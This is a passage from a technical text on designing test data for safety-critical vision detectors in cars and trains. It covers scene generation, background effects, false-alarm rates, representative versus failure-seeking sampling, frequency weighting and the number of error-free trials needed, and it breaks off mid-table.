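In a simulator, engineers can choose both the danger and the combination. Placing every object by hand is slow, and placing objects at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap in space. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, offer a programming language for describing scenes. A program states what must be true of a scene and leaves the rest to chance within limits. For example, the line

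`Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))`

places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side. The car faces along the road by default. Each run of the program produces a different scene that fits the description, and a simulator turns it into images or other sensor data.

For the night-time example, a team could write one short program for each of the 16 cases and let position and walking speed vary. A single program with random clothing and light would be easier to write, but it might miss some pairs. Scenic mainly controls geometry, so the simulator must draw the rain, glare and reflective strips, and the team must check separately that they are realistic.

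Fremont and colleagues used the language to generate images in which one car partly hides another. A car detector trained on a standard simulated dataset did much worse on these images. Replacing part of its training data with images of overlapping cars improved its results on them without making it worse on ordinary scenes.

Scenic also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. They write a program that reproduces the scene, then vary one feature at a time, such as a car's colour or angle, and see when the error disappears. This supplies the repeated recordings that a pairwise test set lacks. Fremont and colleagues have applied Scenic to an aircraft navigation system from Boeing, using a flight simulator.

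### Do people list the right attributes?

All these methods depend on attributes people choose, and a network may be sensitive to others. For example, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss people more often when their arms are straight, an attribute few engineers would have listed beforehand.

One option is to let a model find the attributes. *CIT4DNN* uses a generative model that compresses each image into a short series of numbers and can turn such numbers back into images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that the method divides the space of these numbers into regions and generates images that cover combinations of these regions. It can therefore vary features that have no name. But an engineer cannot ask a camera crew to record "region 4 of number 17", and cannot easily connect that region with a hazard.

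Other researchers still use attributes that humans can understand, but search more of them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses large pretrained models to label existing images, then looks for combinations of attributes with unusually many errors. The method allows for mistakes in the automatic labels, and its test data include RailSem19, a set of railway scenes. Automatic labelling makes long lists of attributes practical, so a team can include some that may turn out not to matter. The search still can't find a weakness that depends on something outside the list.

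The objection is weaker for attributes that determine danger. A person 15 metres ahead is in more danger than one 60 metres ahead, whatever the network responds to, so the test data must include people at short range. Engineers include other attributes, such as clothing, because they guess that these affect detection. They can test the guess by recording several people in different places for the same cell of the grid. If the detector always finds some of them and always misses others, something not on the list affects detection, and the team can look for it. Gladisch and colleagues expect test sets to grow in this way as engineers gain experience with a detector.

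## How are backgrounds chosen for a test dataset?

Choosing targets settles only part of each test image. Engineers also have to choose the background.

Background data serve two purposes. Recordings without any target are used to measure how often the component raises false alarms. Recordings of the same targets in different surroundings are used to check whether the component still detects a person in front of a hedge, a tunnel wall or a parked lorry. A dataset that suits one purpose may not suit the other. A thousand hours of empty motorway cannot be used to test for missed detections because they contain no people, and the total recording time of a thousand staged pedestrian crossings is too short to reveal a false alarm that occurs once a month.

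### Why engineers count false alarms per hour

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 images an hour. Even at an error rate of one false detection in 10,000 images, the component would make 3.6 false detections an hour if its errors were independent.

False detections in successive images are not independent, because one confusing scene stays in view for many images. Suppose the software brakes only after five false detections in a row. If the errors were independent, this would practically never happen. But if errors at the same rate per image came in three-second runs of 30 images, a run would occur about every eight hours, and each would trigger the brakes. The example performance target given earlier allowed only one needless stop in 50,000 hours, so a tester needs to know which case applies.

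Drivers' reports suggest that false alarms cluster. Automotive Fleet describes needless braking in Teslas as happening "often repeatedly in a single drive". In NHTSA's *2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (2026), an owner describes two places in town where a bridge casts a dark shadow on the road and the car suddenly brakes. If that owner passes both bridges twice a day, the car may brake needlessly four times a day, while an identical car in another town may never do so.

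Testers should count a run of false detections as one alarm and divide the number of alarms by the hours driven. Dividing by kilometres makes more sense when alarms occur at fixed places such as bridges, because a faster vehicle passes more of these places in an hour.

### Investigations of needless braking

*Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance systems, in which NHTSA reviewed about 25,900 reports on a population of 695,000 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said this happened on sunny roads with shadows. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

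NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the inquiry in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had updated the software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The regulator said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect. Complaint numbers are also a poor measure of the false-alarm rate, because they rose around recalls and news coverage and omit the hours driven without trouble.

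The inquiry into Daimler trucks allows a better comparison, because NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers four braking systems fitted to the same truck models. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while a system from another supplier, Wabco, had a significantly lower rate of claims. Trucks of the same model probably meet similar bridges and signs, so the braking systems are a more likely cause of the difference than the roads. One of the reports involves a death, so the stakes are also higher than in the Tesla case.

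The evidence on Honda is mixed. A jury cleared the company in a class action, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. But American Honda acknowledges in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" may cause unexpected deceleration in some of these cars, and it supplies dealers with an update.

A vehicle can brake needlessly even when the object it detects is real. In one Zoox robotaxi crash, a motorcycle approached quickly from behind, and Zoox says its software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard. Varghese's *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles* reports that two such crashes injured motorcyclists and that the company recalled the vehicles to update their software. Hyundai recalled over 421,000 vehicles in 2026 because their camera software, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*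 describes as "conservatively tuned", could brake earlier than drivers expected. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) gives a total of 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes with four alleged injuries.

Recordings of empty roads would reveal neither problem. A team testing the whole braking function also needs recordings of ordinary traffic in which other road users come close but the vehicle does not need to brake.

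### How networks come to rely on the background

Backgrounds also affect whether a component finds a real target. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the label, so if most cows in the training images stand on grass, the network learns to use grass as evidence for a cow, much as the earlier network used snow as evidence for a bear.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom et al., 2020) measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Because cutting and pasting can itself confuse a network, the paper compared two edited sets. In one set, a dog appeared on the background of another dog photograph. In the other, it appeared on a background from any class.

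A widely used network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with a matching background and 76.3% of those with a random one. Only the 6-point gap between the last two figures measures the effect of an unsuitable background. Without the matching set, the researchers would have attributed the whole 20-point drop to the background. The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

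Average accuracy doesn't show which combinations of object and background are worst. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. Training on images with randomly mixed backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

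Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on objects placed against increasingly unrelated backgrounds. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most related. When software removed the object and filled the gap, six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of the images on average, even with about 1,000 classes to choose from.

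These models only name the main object in an image. A detector also has to find it, and Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested how well five detectors do this after a change of background. They placed single objects in natural scenes and scored how well each object *o* suits a type of place *s*:

NPMI = log[P(*o*, *s*) / (P(*o*) × P(*s*))] / −log P(*o*, *s*).

P(*o*, *s*) is the share of images that show the object in that type of place, P(*o*) is the share that show the object, and P(*s*) is the share that show the type of place. The score is 0 if the two occur together as often as expected by chance, and it ranges from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together). A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

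Changing the background increased misses by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. The usual overall score did not reflect much of this increase. Faster R-CNN had the largest increase in misses but kept 89% of its overall score. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, because the detectors often proposed no box for them. In the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with any roughly correct box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

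The same pattern was weaker in unedited photographs. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least suitable surroundings than in moderately suitable ones. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the *most* suitable surroundings, so a test team should not assume that familiar scenes are easy. Zlotnikov and colleagues suspect that detectors learn a narrow range of appearances for an object in its usual place.

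Researchers retrained one detector after adding about 9% more images, in which they had altered the object or its background. This reduced misses on ordinary photographs by 9% to 21%, but it also increased the total number of detections by 22% to 36%, so a team that retrains a detector this way should measure false alarms again.

### Choosing the recordings

Long recordings without targets are the natural choice for measuring a false-alarm rate. They need to be continuous because single images cannot show how long a run of errors lasts. Somebody also has to confirm that the recordings contain no targets, and using a detector for this can bias the test. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person and the team discards that recording as "not empty", the team has removed a false alarm from the test. Zlotnikov and colleagues kept only backgrounds without detectable objects, which may partly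 explain why false alarms fell by 33% to 61% in their experiment. It is safer for people to check every detection in the recordings.

Scenes that caused past false alarms form a useful second collection. Engineers can run each new software version on them to see whether an old problem has returned. For the Honda owner's bridges, they should record the shadows at different times of day and add other bridges, since an update might fix the problem at one bridge but not at similar ones. The team can't use these scenes to estimate the number of false alarms per hour, because it chose them for having caused false alarms.

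False alarms can also occur in tests of something else. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether an automated car would recognise a person crossing the road. The test kept failing because the detector mistook a "30" painted on the road for a car, and the vehicle stopped. A tester who recorded only the stop could have concluded that the system had detected the pedestrian.

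Padusinski and colleagues recommend describing surroundings at several levels, from the region and type of scene down to groups of objects and the patterns on their surfaces. They took a lidar network trained on built-up streets in Karlsruhe to a flat meadow near the same city's roads, where it labelled the road more than 5 metres away as vegetation. A list of surface patterns would not have suggested this test, which changed the type of scene.

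To check that targets are found everywhere, engineers can cross a set of targets with a set of backgrounds. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) did this for a seal detector, placing 44 seals that it had already detected into 15 settings each. The detector lost 42 of the 660 seals, or 6.4%. Broken down by setting, the losses look less even:

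| Setting | Seals lost, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Beach | 14 |
| Rocks | 8 |
| Winter | 7 |
| The other 12 settings together | 13 |

The detector hardly ever lost a seal in an office or a city. Sand, rocks and snow hid the animals' features, so the natural settings were harder than the absurd ones. The same experiment also revealed false alarms, because the detector labelled some clouds and studio equipment as seals. For a safety test, the equivalent of the beach is whatever resembles the target in colour and texture, such as dark ballast behind a person in dark clothes. (Objects that look just like a target need the paired tests described earlier.)

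Some test images should have no usable content. In *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018), these "negative test cases" include images from a blocked sensor, images with mixed-up colour channels and images unrelated to the task. The correct output is "invalid", but a bad algorithm is likely to report objects that aren't there. WildDash contains a few such images. A component could pass these tests by labelling every image invalid, so testers also need to count how often it rejects good images. If a train slows down at every rejection, unnecessary rejections delay it much as false alarms do.

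### Learning what clear track looks like

Cameras on trains provide railways with plenty of background images of clear track, but pictures of obstacles are rare because nobody can safely put a fallen tree or a sofa in front of a train to collect them.

A detector trained on a fixed list of objects can miss anything not on the list. In an example from *RailVQA* (2026), a bicycle lies across the rails, and a detector for people and cars reports "No objects" in every frame. The proposed system treats such an empty report as unreliable and passes the images to a vision-language model, which recognises the bicycle. If every empty report triggers this check, nearly all the images the second model receives will show clear track, so its false-alarm rate will be critical.

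Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, start from the plentiful data instead. Their network learns what track looks like, and the system treats anything else on the track as a possible obstacle:

1. They train the network on 26,810 image sections from ordinary railway scenes, plus about 1.3 million unrelated pictures as examples of "not railway". No training image shows an obstacle on a track.
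2. For each pixel, the network looks at a patch of only 21 × 21 pixels and decides whether it shows railway.
3. A map and the train's position tell the system where the track should appear in the image.
4. Pixels that lie within the track but do not look like railway count as suspicious. The system reports an obstacle where enough of them lie close together.

The small patch prevents the network from relying on background. A standard network that sees much more of the image learns that whatever lies between two rails is railway, because it has never seen an exception. It then labels small or dull-coloured obstacles as track. The researchers compared the two using the F1 score,

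F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of obstacles located correctly, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. Their network scored 0.863 and the standard one 0.535. Enlarging the patch to 51 × 51 pixels lowered the score to 0.832.

The researchers made the test obstacles by pasting objects from other photographs onto images of the track and blurring them to fit. Pasted edges may be easier to notice in a small patch than a real branch, so the result needs confirmation with real obstacles. The score of 0.863 is also far from what a railway needs. If misses and false alarms were equally common, about one obstacle in seven would be missed and one report in seven would be false.

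A system that learns the background can also mistake unfamiliar track for an obstacle. The network reported sand between the rails as an obstacle because its training images contained no sand. A second version of the system generates an obstacle-free version of the image and compares it with the original. It coped better with rarely seen types of track, but it failed when an obstacle filled much of the view. For either version, the team has to collect images of every kind of track surface on the route, including grass, sand, snow and level crossings. This is easier than collecting images of every kind of obstacle, as an ordinary detector requires, because a railway can survey its own lines. The errors are also usually safer, because mistaking unfamiliar track for an obstacle causes a needless stop, while missing an unfamiliar obstacle can cause a collision.

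### Judging a train by detection distance

Needless stops still cause delays. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2026 survey, lists safety and minimal delay to trains and road traffic among the requirements for a good detector. Tagiew (2023) makes avoiding false stops the primary goal in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*.

The argument depends on obstacles being rare. Suppose a train meets one obstacle every 1,000 hours and its detector finds 99% of them. In 100,000 hours, the train meets 100 obstacles and the detector misses one. If the detector also raises one false alarm every 100 hours, it causes 1,000 needless emergency stops in that time, ten for every real obstacle. Many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and the stop delays other trains and can damage the vehicle.

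Tagiew therefore proposes limits of 10⁻⁴ false alarms per hour for emergency braking, a figure from an earlier German project, and 10⁻² for sounding the horn, which mainly disturbs people nearby. Even at the stricter limit, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running ten hours a day, would average one needless emergency stop a day.

Once the false-alarm rate is fixed, systems can then be compared by the distance at which they have detected a given percentage of obstacles. A plain miss rate is unsuitable because late detection still helps. The table uses Tagiew's example of a train that approaches a stranded car at 130 km/h and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It assumes that the horn sounds at detection and that the car's driver can hear it from 350 metres.

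| Car detected at | Speed at impact | Warning time for the car's driver |
|---|---|---|
| 652 m | Train stops in time | No collision |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 seconds |
| 300 m | 96 km/h | 10 seconds |
| 100 m | 120 km/h | 3 seconds |
| Contact | 130 km/h | None |

Human drivers rarely achieve the result in the first row. In the measurements that Tagiew collects, the median distance at which they detect a car on the track is 300 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. A system that reliably detected cars at 400 metres would be an improvement, but it would fail a test based only on whether the train could stop.

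Putting false stops first is easier to accept as a rule for comparing systems than as a ranking of harms. Any detector can detect obstacles from farther away if its threshold is lowered, so detection distances mean little unless the false-alarm rates match. The percentage of obstacles used to define the detection distance also matters a great deal. If a system detects 50% of obstacles by 600 metres, the other half could include every person in dark clothing. Reporting the distance by which it detects 95% of people, with separate figures for cars and fallen trees, would reveal this weakness.

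The result also depends on the background recordings. A detector will raise fewer alarms on a straight, fenced line than on one with overhanging branches and sandy track, and Tagiew lists track geometry, weather and time of day among the dataset properties that affect the outcome. Two systems can be compared fairly only if both are tested on the same clear track and the same obstacles.

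## Should test data mirror normal operation or concentrate on hard cases?

A test score depends on both the component and the mix of conditions in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The seller promises 90% accuracy in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats. The customer asks two testers to check this, each using 1,000 photographs.

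| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix as in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it, although both measured correctly. A team can avoid this disagreement by making its test resemble normal operation. But such a test contains few of the situations in which people get hurt, so other engineers fill their tests with hard cases.

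### The case for mirroring operation

A performance target such as "one miss in 5,000 encounters" refers to the encounters a vehicle will have in operation. Wiesbrock argues that a test can support a claim to meet such a target only if its cases occur in the same proportions as in operation, or if the testers correct for the difference. A single failure proves little, because somebody can always find an image that a neural network gets wrong. A failure rate is meaningless unless the testers specify the population of cases it describes.

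In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tried different mixes of test data on a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians, whose developer put its accuracy at about 95.5%. Test sets spread evenly over the combinations of labels gave clearly different results. Giving each label its proper frequency, while ignoring links between labels, brought the results much closer to the developer's figure, and including the links brought them closer still. It made little difference whether the label frequencies came from the dataset or from public statistics and the researchers' own experience, which is encouraging for teams that have only rough figures.

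However, the test pictures came from the training data, so the experiment shows that a tester and a developer can agree, but it does not show that the 95.5% would hold on a street. In a second experiment, with an object detector, test sets that covered all pairs, then triples, then quadruples of labels differed increasingly from the mix in the original data. Covering combinations therefore makes the raw score less representative, although it is useful for finding gaps.

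An average over representative data can still hide a high miss rate for one group, as the overall rate did for children. In Wiesbrock's example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock proposes testing each group separately against the same limit, keeping the other attributes at the frequencies they have within that group.

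### A probabilistic ontology

To draw representative test cases, a team needs to know how often each combination of conditions occurs. Writing down a probability for every combination is hopeless for a railway line with its weather, signals and crossings. Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistic ontology, which extends the structured list of attributes and values with probabilities that software can mostly work out:

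1. The team lists the attributes and their values, such as snow, rain or no precipitation.
2. It enters how often each value occurs, ignoring all other attributes. Weather services can supply the figures for rain, and railway institutes those for types of line.
3. It enters dependencies as short rules. A logical rule might exclude snow in warm weather. A functional rule might give a curve for temperature over the day, with a setting for how closely the temperature follows it.
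4. Software calculates the probabilities of the combinations. It keeps the frequencies from step 2 fixed and follows the rules as closely as those frequencies allow. The result is a Bayesian network, from which the team can draw test cases at random.

A small invented example shows what step 4 does. Suppose it is warm 70% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If software combined these figures without a rule, 3.5% of the test cases would show snow in warm weather. The rule moves all the snow to cold days:

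| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The totals have not changed, but it now snows in one cold case out of six.

In Wiesbrock's train example, software first picks the type of line at random, with a probability of 40% for freight lines and 10% for urban lines. It then randomly picks the number of track sections, from three to seven, and a length class, a curvature class and a direction for each section. These depend on the type of line, so high-speed lines mostly get long, nearly straight sections. The result is an abstract test case, which might be a track of five sections, the first short and curving left, the second long and almost straight. To make it concrete, the software picks an exact length and radius within each class and joins the sections with smooth transition curves. It adds weather, signals,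 road crossings and stations in the same way, and a simulator can then turn the scene into images.

The model is still preliminary. Its cars don't slow down as they approach a crossing, and many of its probabilities are split equally among the possible outcomes. Wiesbrock leaves a comparison with conventional test methods to future work.

Testers also have to decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the component is equally likely to fail on every case within a group, though Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice. If "night rain" includes people in dark coats and people in reflective jackets, the measured miss rate still depends on how many of each the testers happened to record.

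### The case for hunting failures

A good component gets most of a representative test right. If a detector misses one person in 1,000, a random test with 1,000 people will contain one miss on average, and engineers can learn very little from one miss about what to fix. *DeepSample* (2024) notes that selecting test data to mirror operation can waste much of the labelling effort on inputs that an accurate network already gets right.

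*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes simulator tests of a commercial self-driving truck system. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while software added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers compared random errors with those chosen by two methods, each trained on about 1,000 runs to find dangerous errors.

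| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | None |
| By reinforcement learning | 300 | 94.6% |
| By a diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

Neither percentage is the truck's collision rate, because the methods looked for harmful errors, and the random errors came from an assumed limit on sensor accuracy, not from measurements of a real sensor. The method with the most collisions also found the least plausible errors and tended to repeat a single pattern, while the diffusion model found likelier and more varied ones. The searches were still useful to the engineers. In five of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck could still have braked in time, which suggests a problem in the planning software. Errors along the road also mattered more than sideways errors, so a perception team would know which to reduce first.

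Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, bring the same attitude to the choice of images. In defect-based testing, a good test case is one that can reveal a defect at reasonable cost. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the kind of defect it can expose. Scenario coverage, for instance, exposes missing conditions.
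2. Apply the measure to the existing test data. If the result is below the target, add data.
3. Run the component on the new data. If it does worse than before, the new data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other kinds of defect.

They tried this on two components, one that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway track in images. The track score measures overlap, like WildDash's, so higher is better.

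| Component | Measure | Original images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Misses | 3.33% | 32.6% with snow |
| Stop signs | Misses | 3.33% | 98.33% on images synthesised to trigger new patterns of activity in the network |
| Railway track | Overlap | 57.68% | 43.87% with fog |
| Railway track | Overlap | 57.89% | 4.83% with random pixel noise (4.93% in the paper's text) |

The fog result is the most useful. The railway images already covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but the labels didn't include fog, so this coverage gave no information about performance in fog. Since the researchers added fog to the same images, the drop of almost 14 points comes from the fog effect, not a change of scene.

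All the changes were artificial, though. Software-drawn snow may be harder or easier for a network than real snow, and a camera may never produce noise as strong as in the last row. Sahu and Carlan say engineers should check whether artificial inputs can occur in operation. Until someone does, the 98.33% shows that the network can fail badly on some images, but not that it will fail on any real stop sign.

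### Oversample, then weight

A team can have both the hard cases and a meaningful average. It tests hard conditions more often than they occur, measures the miss rate in each condition separately, and weights each rate by how common the condition is:

operational miss rate = Σ *f*_c × *p*_c,

where *f*_c is the share of encounters that take place in condition *c* and *p*_c is the miss rate in that condition. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to estimate how often language models for code fail. Wiesbrock's two testers could also have used it, and both would have arrived at 90.7%.

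Suppose 95% of a detector's encounters with people happen in clear weather, where it misses 0.1%, and 5% in night rain, where it misses 4%. The operational rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%. A team with 2,000 test encounters could divide them in either of these ways:

| Test encounters | Expected misses in clear weather | Expected misses in night rain | Miss rate without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
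| 1,900 clear, 100 night rain | 1.9 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 of each | 1 | 40 | 2.05% |

The even mix gives engineers ten times as many misses in night rain to study. After weighting, it also estimates the operational rate slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points instead of 0.12. Testing more hard cases therefore has no drawback here, as long as the team doesn't report the 2.05% as the rate to expect on the road.

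The estimate is most precise when the number of tests in each condition is proportional to *f*_c × √(*p*_c(1 − *p*_c)), a rule called Neyman allocation. In this example, about a quarter of the tests would be in night rain, five times its share of operation. (Wiesbrock and Großmann print the formula without the square root, which would put two thirds of the tests there.) The team doesn't know the miss rates beforehand, so it needs a small trial run to estimate them.

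Weighting works only if the images within each condition are a representative sample of that condition. Sahu and Carlan's third step can violate this requirement. If a team collects 1,000 images of night rain and keeps the 100 that the detector handles worst, the measured miss rate for night rain will be far too high, and weighting the condition as a whole cannot correct it. The 100 images are still useful for debugging, but they belong in a separate collection.

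Engineers can also favour likely failures within a condition, as long as they know each image's chance of selection. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes a method that selects tests from a large pool of unlabelled operational data. It usually picks inputs that seem likely to fail, for example because the network is unsure or because they differ from its training data. About one pick in five is random, in case those signs are misleading. The method then corrects its accuracy estimate for the uneven selection. In the simplest version of such a correction, an image that was four times as likely to be picked counts a quarter as much. The method found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. *DeepSample* warns that selection methods without known probabilities,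 such as some that group similar inputs, don't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

Salay and colleagues use weighting in a safety case for a car that relies on a lidar detector as it approaches a stopped vehicle. They replace the measured values with cautious upper limits, and they treat crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, as a separate condition.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
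|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on a dangerous series of misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but only 67 such frames were tested, so the upper limit on its miss rate is much higher there. The chance of a dangerous series (at least 14 misses in 55 frames) rises steeply with the miss rate, so crowded scenes account for 89% of the total risk limit after weighting. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5%, the total would have been about nine times lower with the same detector. The calculation assumes independent misses, which Salay and colleagues consider unrealistic for unusual cars, but it shows why a rare condition needs more than its proportional share of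 tests.

### How well does anyone know the frequencies?

When test results are weighted by how often each condition occurs in operation, part of the uncertainty in the estimated miss rate comes from those frequencies rather than from the detector's performance. In the earlier example, the operational miss rate is 0.18% if night rain makes up 2% of encounters and 0.49% if it makes up 10%. The weights also have to be based on encounters rather than hours. If it rains during 5% of driving hours but people are half as common on the road at those times, only about 2.6% of encounters happen in the rain.

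Salay and colleagues suggest taking frequencies from weather bureaus and vehicle sales statistics, and point out that the frequencies vary from place to place. For aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends basing frequencies on real data if they exist, otherwise on representative simulations, then on a physically reasonable assumption, and finally on expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, developers mark the frequency as undefined.

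The same paper measures how far a dataset departs from the intended frequencies. It rejects the chi-squared test, a standard check, as unsuitable for large datasets, where even trivial differences become statistically significant. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead,

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the intended share of each value and *Q* its share in the data. The paper proposes to call a value below 0.05 excellent and a value of 0.5 or more a failure, and says that these limits are guidance and not regulation.

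A dataset can have a low divergence and still be seriously short of hard cases. Suppose night rain should make up 5% of a dataset but makes up only 1%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.04, which counts as excellent, yet the unweighted miss rate would be 0.14% instead of 0.3%. The even mix has a divergence of 0.49, and so does a dataset with no night rain, under the paper's rule for empty categories. A team can correct only the even mix by weighting, even though the two divergences are the same.

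These checks treat the intended frequencies as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, treat them as uncertain and combine expectations with observations. If engineers expect a condition to have share *y*, and then observe it *k* times in *n* encounters, the estimated share is

(*n*₀*y* + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*),

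where *n*₀ states how many observations the expectation is worth. Because nobody can defend a single value of *n*₀, the method uses a range and reports the result as an interval.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example with 1,600 test scenarios in 32 categories, with extra weight on bad weather, towns, night, heavy traffic and low speeds. They measure the distance between the test and reality as half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share, and report values from 0.0011 to 0.0045. These are surprisingly small for a test that deliberately departs from reality. They grow with *n*₀ just as they would if the test's own counts had been used as the observations from operation, in which case the method largely compared the test with itself. Comparing the test directly with the assumed real-world frequencies, using the probabilities and weights in the paper, gives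 a distance of about 0.11, more than 20 times the largest reported value. The example illustrates the calculation but doesn't show that the test was representative. The researchers acknowledge that test data and estimates of reality often come from the same limited source, which can hide biases they share.

The interval in their example can also be too narrow, because it varies only *n*₀. Suppose engineers expect night rain in 5% of encounters and then observe it in 12 of 100. As *n*₀ goes from 5 to 20, the estimated share falls only from 11.7% to 10.8%. But 12 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 20%, which puts the operational miss rate between 0.37% and 0.88%.

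Often a team doesn't need the exact frequency. If the limit on the operational miss rate is 0.5%, the detector in the example meets it as long as night rain makes up less than about 10% of encounters. Showing that the share is below 10% is easier than showing that it is 5%, and a company can keep it below 10% by leaving vehicles in the depot on rainy nights. A stricter option is to require the detector to meet the 0.5% limit in every condition. The average then meets the limit whatever the frequencies, but a detector that misses 4% in night rain would fail.

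Neither option measures performance in a condition that the test leaves out. If fog makes up 0.5% of encounters and the test contains none, the team has to allow for the detector missing everyone in fog, which raises the upper limit on the operational miss rate from 0.3% to 0.8%.

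## How much test data is enough, and where does the result hold?

Suppose a team adds fog to its test, and the detector finds all five people in the fog recordings. This is weak evidence, because a detector that misses one person in three would also find all five 13% of the time. The team can calculate how many people the recordings need to include.

### The zero-failure bound

If a component makes an error with probability *r* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When this chance is 5% or less, an error-free test would be a surprising result for a component with an error rate of *r* or higher. The team can then conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for *n* gives

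*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

| Limit on the error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% (the earlier target of one miss in 5,000) | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

When the limit *r* is small, the required number of trials is close to 3/*r*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, while making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

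The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, meaning that a component exactly at the limit would pass one such test in 20 by luck. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that engineers cannot infer from this how good a component that passed is.

ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to driving distance, and the reasoning also works for driving time. The earlier example allowed one needless emergency stop in 50,000 hours. To support that limit, a team has to drive about 150,000 hours without a needless stop, which takes a hundred cars about six months at eight hours a day.

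### When some errors occur

A test with errors can still support a limit, but it has to be longer. These are the numbers for a limit of 0.1%:

| Errors seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
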